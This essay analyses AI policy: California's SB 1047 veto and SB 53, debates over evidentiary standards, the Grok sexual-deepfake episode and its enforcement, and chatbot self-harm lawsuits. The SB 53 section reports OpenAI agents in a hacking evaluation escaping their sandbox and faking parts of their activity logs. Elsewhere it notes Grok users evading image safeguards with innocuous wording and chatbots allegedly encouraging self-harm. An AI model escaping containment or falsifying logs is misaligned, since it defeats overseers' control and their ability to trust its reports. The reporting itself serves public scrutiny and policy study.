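Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against disasters such as mass deaths or crippled public infrastructure. In August 2024, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

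Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (Newsom, 2024). He also had objections that more evidence would not have met. He said the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and applied whether or not anyone was using a model for something risky. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. In reply, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

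When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li led the working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June.

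The group argued that evidence should include simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other industries, as well as observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They said the evidence that AI could help novices make biological or chemical weapons had grown since the veto. For example, one OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

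They also found that developers disclosed little. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects in use. The group therefore favoured more public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It took no position on any particular bill.

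Three weeks later Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand another bill, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What changed between the two bills

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described both bills in an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, less than three weeks before Newsom signed the second.

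| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Safeguards before training, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it |
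| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a dangerous model down | No requirement |
| Release | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban; publish a report with each new model |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Say how far outsiders took part in assessing risks |
| Oversight | A new state board with power to update the rules' scope | The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year |
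| Incidents | Reporting required, on different terms | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who deal with safety risks, but not for contractors |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain how they plan to do so. Suppose a company finds that its new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable, but SB 53 allows the release as long as the company publishes a summary of its assessment and follows its own plan.

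Penalties are also much lower in SB 53 than in SB 1047. For a model that took $100 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first offence that caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined.

The year of study explains only some of these differences. The working group contributed the emphasis on disclosure and much of the system for reporting incidents, including a channel for the public. But the Assembly committee first approved a stronger version of SB 53, with independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million and whistleblower protection for contractors. Legislators later removed all three to meet opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying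 by the technology industry.

Legislators went against the working group's advice in at least two of their final choices. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but legislators dropped the audits. It had also cautioned against using company size to decide which developers the law covers, because small firms can build powerful models, but legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Business groups quoted that caution when they opposed the bill. Both opponents and supporters of a law can therefore draw arguments from a scientific assessment, even when its authors take no side.

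### Why the available evidence may mislead

The computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise Newsom's veto message, among other examples, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept the use of evidence but object to a high *evidentiary standard*, meaning a demand for strong proof of harm before a government adopts a rule. They argue that the evidence on AI is biased, so a government that acts only on what researchers have shown will neglect some problems.

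The bias has several sources:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- **Some harms are hard to measure.** Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people fairly easily, but the model may still describe that group in subtly different terms, which is much harder to detect.
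- **Some harms have no precedent.** The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and its good record helped engineers to neglect safety warnings.
- **Researchers are not typical of the people AI affects.** Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, so it may miss discrimination by caste in India.
- **The industry does and funds much of the research.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

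Most of these could hide present harms as easily as future ones. Casper and colleagues also quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who called rules on AI discrimination a "solution in search of a problem" for lack of "massive evidence". Opponents of regulation can therefore demand proof about biased hiring software as well as about AI-designed weapons.

However, industry research does not always play down danger. The working group took much of its evidence on weapons from reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about their own models. These companies may exaggerate, or publish only what suits them, but they have not simply kept quiet about risk the way Microsoft did over Bing Chat.

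### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to document their work. A substantive rule is like a ban on a food ingredient, and a process rule is like a required nutrition label. Thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will supply the missing evidence.

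They list 15 goals for evidence-seeking policy. The table explains seven of them and compares each with SB 53.

| Goal | What it would reveal | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Register advanced models with the government | Which models exist, including those a company uses only internally | No, but large developers send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Independent risk assessment | Whether a company's own safety results hold up | No, only a statement of how far outsiders were involved |
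| Monitoring after release | What people actually use a model for, and with what effects | No |
| Document shutdown procedures | Whether a company has any way to stop its own model | No |
| Compare companies' safety documents in court | Whether a defendant skipped precautions that its competitors took | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Dangers that managers would prefer to keep quiet | Partly |
| Report incidents | How often things go wrong, and how | Yes, but only for severe incidents |

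By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals in February 2025. Britain and the United States had each met one, by having an AI safety institute. No jurisdiction they examined had the rule on comparing documents in court.

They argue that the law has to require documents because companies otherwise have a reason not to write them. Lawyers commonly warn firms that an engineer's email about a dangerous design may help an opponent win a lawsuit. A company that never writes the email looks safer in court than one that investigates the danger and records it.

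Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the paperwork is too burdensome by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of it. They also address the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

Business groups complained that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. These are fair points about how to write a reporting rule, but hardly reasons to go without the information. A bigger weakness of reporting requirements is that a government could keep collecting reports for years while repeatedly putting off substantive rules.

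### The tobacco and fossil fuel comparisons

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have used the demand for more evidence before. They print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess who said what. One comes from a cancer doctor who, testifying on tobacco in 1965, told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third comes from the letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues sent Newsom about SB 1047.

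The working group told the histories of the same two industries in more detail. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s, and a 1954 study found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they funded organisations that called for further study, and one executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The four largest companies did not settle with 52 states and territories until 1998, after long litigation, and the settlement cost them at least $200 billion over 25 years.

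Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25 percent by 2000 and linked the rise to melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

These histories strongly support compulsory disclosure, because in both cases the companies held evidence that the public needed. They are less useful for judging whether Newsom should have signed SB 1047. When the doctor testified in 1965, the US Surgeon General had already linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that an AI model had caused mass deaths. The guessing game shows that the argument from uncertainty is easy to abuse, but not that Lofgren was abusing it,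 since the same words can be right in one case and wrong in another. The working group explicitly said that it was not accusing AI companies of sharing the tobacco industry's motives.

### How far the two sides agree

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that July, is the best-known defence of a high evidentiary standard. Twenty people wrote it, including all three leaders of the California working group. They write that evidence should obviously inform policy but that this is "far from inevitable" in a messy political process. Seventeen of them had published an article on the subject in 2024, arguing that if policymakers want "highly committal" policy, the risks behind it should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues criticise that 2024 article at length.

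The argument is strongest for rules that have large downsides and are hard to undo. A state that bans a type of model may lose useful medical research, and may gain nothing if it has misjudged the danger. Regulators can also misjudge danger by relying on training compute thresholds, which can go out of date quickly. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that this would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

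To get better evidence, the 2024 article called for a registry, evaluations, deliberate attacks on models to find their flaws, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues reply that it gave regulators no particular role in these measures. They also call its four milestones "unworkably vague" and point out that the first, a taxonomy of risks, arguably existed already. Their criticism fits the 2024 article better than the later work in California. There, two of the same researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, were the lead writers of a report that recommended specific disclosures and reporting duties.

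Bommasani's group and Casper's group agree on the main practical question. Both want developers to disclose more, outsiders to test models and companies to report incidents, all before anyone has settled how dangerous AI is. Both also accept that weak evidence can be a reason to hold back on costly restrictions.

They still disagree about *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. The working group wanted policymakers to make it central to their decisions. Casper and colleagues warn that it can become an excuse for delay, citing the investor Martin Casado, who argued that governments should not regulate in new ways until they understand this risk. They add that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so a government that waited for certainty would never act.

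They also distrust some of the people making the argument. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including Li, had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The article did not disclose these ties, which was a serious omission in an article about policy. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not say what they were. The ties do not seem to have made the working group's advice especially friendly to industry, however, since business lobbying helped remove protections that the advice supported.

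### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of the company's own safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disputed the accusation. The law is meant to work this way, by letting outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published plan. The case also fits the criticism in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

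Whistleblowers may not help as much as legislators had hoped. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Contractors have none, so an outside tester hired to attack a company's model could lose the contract for reporting what the test revealed.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a much harder test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack to the state.

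KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it is unclear whether the exclusion applies. The Assembly committee describes it as part of a fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The exclusion covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But this category also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and officials may have concluded that the incident did not meet that requirement.

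The working group probably deserves less blame for this gap than the legislators whose late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. To learn from near misses, an industry needs reports of accidents in which nobody died. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When the state sued OpenAI in November, the front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited older laws and not SB 53.

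Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for avoiding rigid technical requirements and pre-release approvals. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls it a "critical first step" that has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but says California must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The paper is not neutral, since Cuéllar co-wrote it and the law grew out of his working group's advice. The law's value as a source of evidence is still hard to judge, because the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, more than two years after the veto.

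### Obstruction or a route to a law

The demand for evidence delayed action in California. The governor cited the need for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, though he might have vetoed it anyway, given his other objections and the opposition from the industry, including OpenAI's leaders.

What followed looks much more like a route to a law than like the campaign by tobacco companies, which kept asking for more research for decades after the answer was clear. The experts Newsom chose finished within nine months and rejected the view that governments must wait for observed harm. Wiener used their recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed. The developer Anthropic supported the bill partly because it followed the group's approach.

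The charge of obstruction fits the summer of 2025 better. The experts had reported by then, and opponents still managed to remove the audits and most of the maximum fine. More evidence would not have prevented this, because companies' objections to audits did not come from a lack of evidence.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thinks it could have led to mandatory audits and measures to prevent such incidents. They may be right, but both have an interest in the answer, and nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the flaw that let the agents out. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the attack happened, so the year's delay does not explain the missing report. The law did not apply because of how legislators had defined an incident.

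Real incidents seem to have influenced Newsom more than the experts did. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI agents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Congress could still undo some of this work. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The working group had described a similar problem with tobacco, where weaker federal regulation overrode states that wanted to do more.

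## Sexual deepfakes and emergency measures against them

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account was posting the results in public. Anyone with an X account could see this harm, whereas the disasters that California's governor had asked for evidence about had mostly not happened. Several authorities acted within days without waiting for a scientific assessment, but holding the companies to account has taken much longer.

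### How many people sexual deepfakes affect

The UN Scientific Panel's figure of 1.2 million children comes from 11 countries in the global South with a combined population below 1 billion. The United Nations report cites a study for the figure but does not explain the method. According to Johnson, panel member Sonia Livingstone said that "up to one child per classroom reported" that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them. Researchers therefore seem to have reached the estimate by scaling up children's own reports. The words "up to" matter because one child in every classroom in all 11 countries would probably come to far more than 1.2 million.

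The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. These may be a small part of what exists. In the UN Women survey of women human rights defenders, activists and journalists, 6 percent said they had been victims of deepfakes or digitally manipulated images. These women probably attract more abuse than most people, and some of the images may not have been sexual.

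Researchers could measure the Grok episode more directly because so many of the images were public. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports an early count produced for the research group AI Forensics. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports the *New York Times*' own estimate and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse.

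| Count | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, which an AI model classified | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, which two AI models classified and reporters spot-checked | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days |
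| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in total; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 in total |

These figures count images, and nobody knows how many people the images show. The CCDH also counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it did not look at the original photos or establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. If a woman asked Grok to edit her own photo to show her in a bikini, the total would include that image.

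The estimate for children is the least certain because it rests on 101 images. Even if the CCDH classified every one correctly, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding because the estimate is not a minimum and a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

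This uncertainty was too small to affect the decision to act. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even the lowest estimate for Grok's images is more than 40 times that number, although a still image takes less work to make than a video.

### What X and xAI did

Reports that Grok would remove women's clothes in pictures appeared in May 2025, about a month after X users became able to edit pictures by writing to Grok's account. The blocks and investigations came only after the number of these images rose sharply more than seven months later.

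X and xAI gave their own account of those weeks to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which published it in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Some users then got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". The companies said they learned of the problem on 28 December and began to investigate. The same day, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls.

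Most of the damage came after that. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January the account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

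X therefore took 11 days after learning of the problem to impose its first restriction, and 17 days to ban the images. A lack of research does not explain either delay. The company could have switched off image editing on 28 December while its engineers worked on a better fix.

The restrictions helped. AI Forensics had found people in minimal clothing in more than half of its first sample, but the share had fallen to close to 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. After the second restriction, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

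Some of the problem persisted for months. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI had still not cleaned up its platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' findings that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

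### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

French ministers took the first official step on 2 January, when they reported the images to prosecutors and called them "manifestly illegal". The table shows how the main government responses began and the latest known step in each.

| Authority | First steps | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 January: ministers report the images to prosecutors | 20 April: Musk misses a hearing, and prosecutors say they will continue |
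| Britain's media regulator, Ofcom | 5 January: contacts X; 12 January: opens an investigation | 14 October: narrows the investigation, which remains open |
| European Commission | 8 January: extends an order to preserve documents; 26 January: opens an investigation | 3 December: still undecided |
| Indonesia | 10 January: blocks Grok | 1 February: restores access |
| Malaysia | 11 January: blocks Grok | 23 January: restores access |
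| Canada's privacy commissioner | 15 January: opens an investigation | 11 June: finds that the companies broke the law, but leaves the case unresolved |
| Philippines | 16 January: blocks Grok | 21 January: restores access |

California's attorney general also opened an investigation on 14 January. Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator opened its own on 17 February.

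The blocks were a first response and took effect almost immediately. The investigations are meant to hold those responsible to account, but the two biggest had not reached even a provisional finding 11 months after the flood of images. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026), the European Commission said when it opened its case that the risks "seem to have materialised". In December, it was still not ready to rule.

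Ofcom's slowness comes mainly from legal procedure. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator must publish provisional findings and let the company respond before it decides. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but needs a court order to have a site blocked. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, defended the process as a way to ensure that any findings "stick", according to Choose's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*. This is reasonable when a company can afford to appeal, but it does little to help women whose pictures are still circulating.

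Ofcom also lacked power over part of the problem. On 3 February, it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, which left only X (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). British law restricts what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

A court in Amsterdam moved faster. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works on online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were too slow. On 26 March the court prohibited Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their explicit consent and from producing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while users could still exploit it in these ways. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000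 a day, capped at €10 million according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. X would reach the cap after 100 days, and a company owned by SpaceX could treat that sum as a modest business expense.

Offlimits (2026) argues that the ruling applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. The argument is logical, but the images still on Grok in June suggest that the ruling had limited effect outside the Netherlands.

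Victims have also gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January over sexualised images that users had made from her photos, including one of her as a child. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the British member of parliament Jess Asato sued in June. The city of Baltimore brought a consumer-protection case. In December, Vergnolle still described the central allegations, that xAI had trained Grok on abuse images and left out standard safeguards, as accusations and claims.

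### Whether the counts triggered action

The timing suggests that officials began to respond without the large counts. Bouchaud collected the AI Forensics data on 2 January, the day French ministers went to prosecutors. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) came out on 5 January, the day Ofcom contacted X. An earlier, smaller estimate came from the AI detection company Copyleaks, which found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Ofcom and the Canadian commissioner both said they opened their investigations after widespread reports, and much of that reporting simply described the images and the people in them.

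Quick counts may have added pressure a few days later. Futurism (2026) dates a 24-hour analysis by researcher Genevieve Oh to 7 January, just before X's first restriction and the three national blocks. The analysis put the output at more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour, a figure that ministers and journalists could easily repeat.

The best-known estimates came too late to have caused any of these measures. The *New York Times* published its own figure and the CCDH's on 22 January, after X had imposed both restrictions and all three countries had blocked Grok. The Canadian commissioner's report says the investigation followed news of "millions" of images, but the investigation began a week before those estimates appeared. The estimates could at most have influenced later steps, such as the European Commission's decision to open a case on 26 January, and by then the Commission had already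 been preserving evidence for more than two weeks.

No formal assessment was needed either. The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February, after all three blocks had ended. The Canadian commissioner declined to take a position on how many harmful images there were. It was enough that the images existed and that the companies did not deny it. The commissioner could then decide whether the people in them had given valid consent, which does not depend on how many images there were.

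Research was more useful for checking whether the companies' fixes worked. AI Forensics repeated its measurements in mid-January, and Ofcom announced an audit in which its own researchers would test X and Grok in February and March. The Dutch court granted its order partly because there was justified doubt about whether the companies' measures worked. The Canadian commissioner left the case unresolved for a similar reason, finding that X and xAI had not shown that their new safeguards fully dealt with the problem.

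Studying the risks before the launch might have prevented much of the harm. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle examined the three annual reports X had produced and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Because X was assessing itself, the reports are little evidence about independent scientific bodies, but they show that requiring a company to study a risk achieves little when it can choose what to leave out.

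X has also made outside research harder. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for AlgorithmWatch, reports that X blocked the organisation's research into sexual images made without consent. In 2023, Musk sued the CCDH over its research on hate speech, but a judge dismissed the case. Critics who say there is already enough evidence are right about the publicly visible Grok images, but the evidence about private use is much weaker, and the companies hold most of it.

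### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the main emergency remedy is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, before the Grok episode. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or AI-generated (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). It also requires platforms to remove such images, but Congress gave companies a year to prepare, so this requirement took effect only on 19 May 2026, more than four months after the flood of deepfakes on X.

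The removal process has four steps:

1. The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed notice. It has to identify the image and state in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication.
2. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid notice. It must also remove known identical copies, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).
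3. If the platform fails to act, or has no way to receive notices, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, through a website it set up for this purpose.
4. The FTC can investigate and seek a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

The duty covers most websites and apps that host user content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A victim does not have to go to court first, and the platform can usually check a notice by looking at the image.

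In the week before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The day after the deadline, it warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) also suggested practical steps, such as giving each request a number so victims can follow its progress. These early measures show that the agency was ready, but judging whether platforms meet the 48-hour limit would require figures on how many valid notices they receive and how fast they respond.

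The warnings to the 12 companies also show a limit of the law. The FTC told them by letter that they appeared to have no process for removal requests, but it did not order them to stop offering the tools. A nudify site that sets up a working complaints form could satisfy the removal duty and stay in business, while its customers make new images faster than victims can report them.

The Act would also not have covered many of the Grok images. It applies to nudity and sexual acts, so it probably excludes a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating she finds it. Canadian legislators noticed a similar gap in the spring of 2026 and amended a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" images. They rejected a broader proposal that would have included images of people in transparent bathing suits or covered in blood.

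### What acting fast costs

A short deadline makes wrongful removal more likely. A platform that takes too long over a notice risks a $53,088 penalty, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object. Someone could use a false notice to take down a news photograph or the work of an adult performer who had consented. It is not yet clear how often this happens. But a platform can reverse a wrongful removal by restoring the picture, whereas nobody can recall an abusive picture after strangers have saved it.

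National blocks are cruder because they also cut off everyone who used Grok for something harmless. People can often get around them with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. A block also doesn't stop users abroad, so Indonesia's block did not protect an Indonesian woman from someone in Texas who had her photograph.

The blocks did not last long either. The Philippine one ended after 5 days, Malaysia's after 12 and Indonesia's after 22. The Philippines restored access after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia did so after X added safeguards, so the blocks may have won some concessions. But X had announced its main restriction on 14 January, before the Philippine block began, and several governments were pressing it at the same time, so nobody can say how much the blocks added. By lifting the blocks, governments also gave up their strongest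 leverage before anyone had established that the safeguards worked.

Threatening to block a platform can also start a political fight. When the British prime minister said that all options were open, including a ban on X, Musk accused the government of wanting an excuse for censorship. A member of the US Congress called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X.

Even quick removal came too late for many victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still available on X as of 15 January. Where X had removed a post, people with the image's direct address could still open it. X also could not remove copies that users had saved or sent elsewhere. A working safeguard in December would have helped these victims more than any removal in January.

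### Why governments could act so soon

Governments had several advantages here that they often lack with other AI harms, most importantly that they could see the harm. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program may never learn that a program was involved, but a woman on X could find the altered picture under her own post. An official could tell from the picture that something was wrong, without commissioning a study.

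It was also clear that Grok had made the images, because the user's request and Grok's picture appeared in the same public thread and X and xAI acknowledged it. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that users bore primary responsibility for what they generated. The commissioner rejected this because X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business. More data on the number of images would not have changed this legal judgement.

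Existing laws covered much of the conduct. French prosecutors could rely on an offence that carries up to two years in prison, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images*. The Philippines cited its laws on child pornography and cybercrime, and Canada used a general privacy law. In 2025 Britain had passed a law against creating intimate images without consent, but had not yet brought it into force. On 12 January the government said it would do so that week.

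New rules have followed anyway. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs another prohibition when it has not finished enforcing its existing rules. The ban does let regulators act before an image spreads, because it applies to the tool itself, but it will depend on the same kind of enforcement.

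Nobody depends on a chatbot's ability to make images of strangers in bikinis, so suspending the feature for a month would also have done little harm to anyone but X.

Grok's private app and website suggest how much these advantages matter. Grok made sexual images there too, some of them more graphic than those on X, but outsiders could not easily see or count them. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count them either. The restrictions that X announced in January did not apply to the app or website. xAI did not limit their image generator to paying subscribers until March, which reduced the number of people who could use it but did not prevent subscribers from using it to undress people in images.

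## Chatbots and self-harm under a federal study, lawsuits and state laws

Conversations with chatbots are as private as the images people made in Grok's app, and harm from them is harder to establish. When a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the family may have every message and still not know what would have happened without the chatbot. In the United States, a federal agency has studied the problem while families, state legislators and state attorneys general have acted on it, so we can compare the speed and results of the two approaches.

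### The sequence of events

Character.AI lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued its maker, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then accused the platform of giving their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm or violence, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to take his own life.

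| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces new safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC announces its study of seven companies |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
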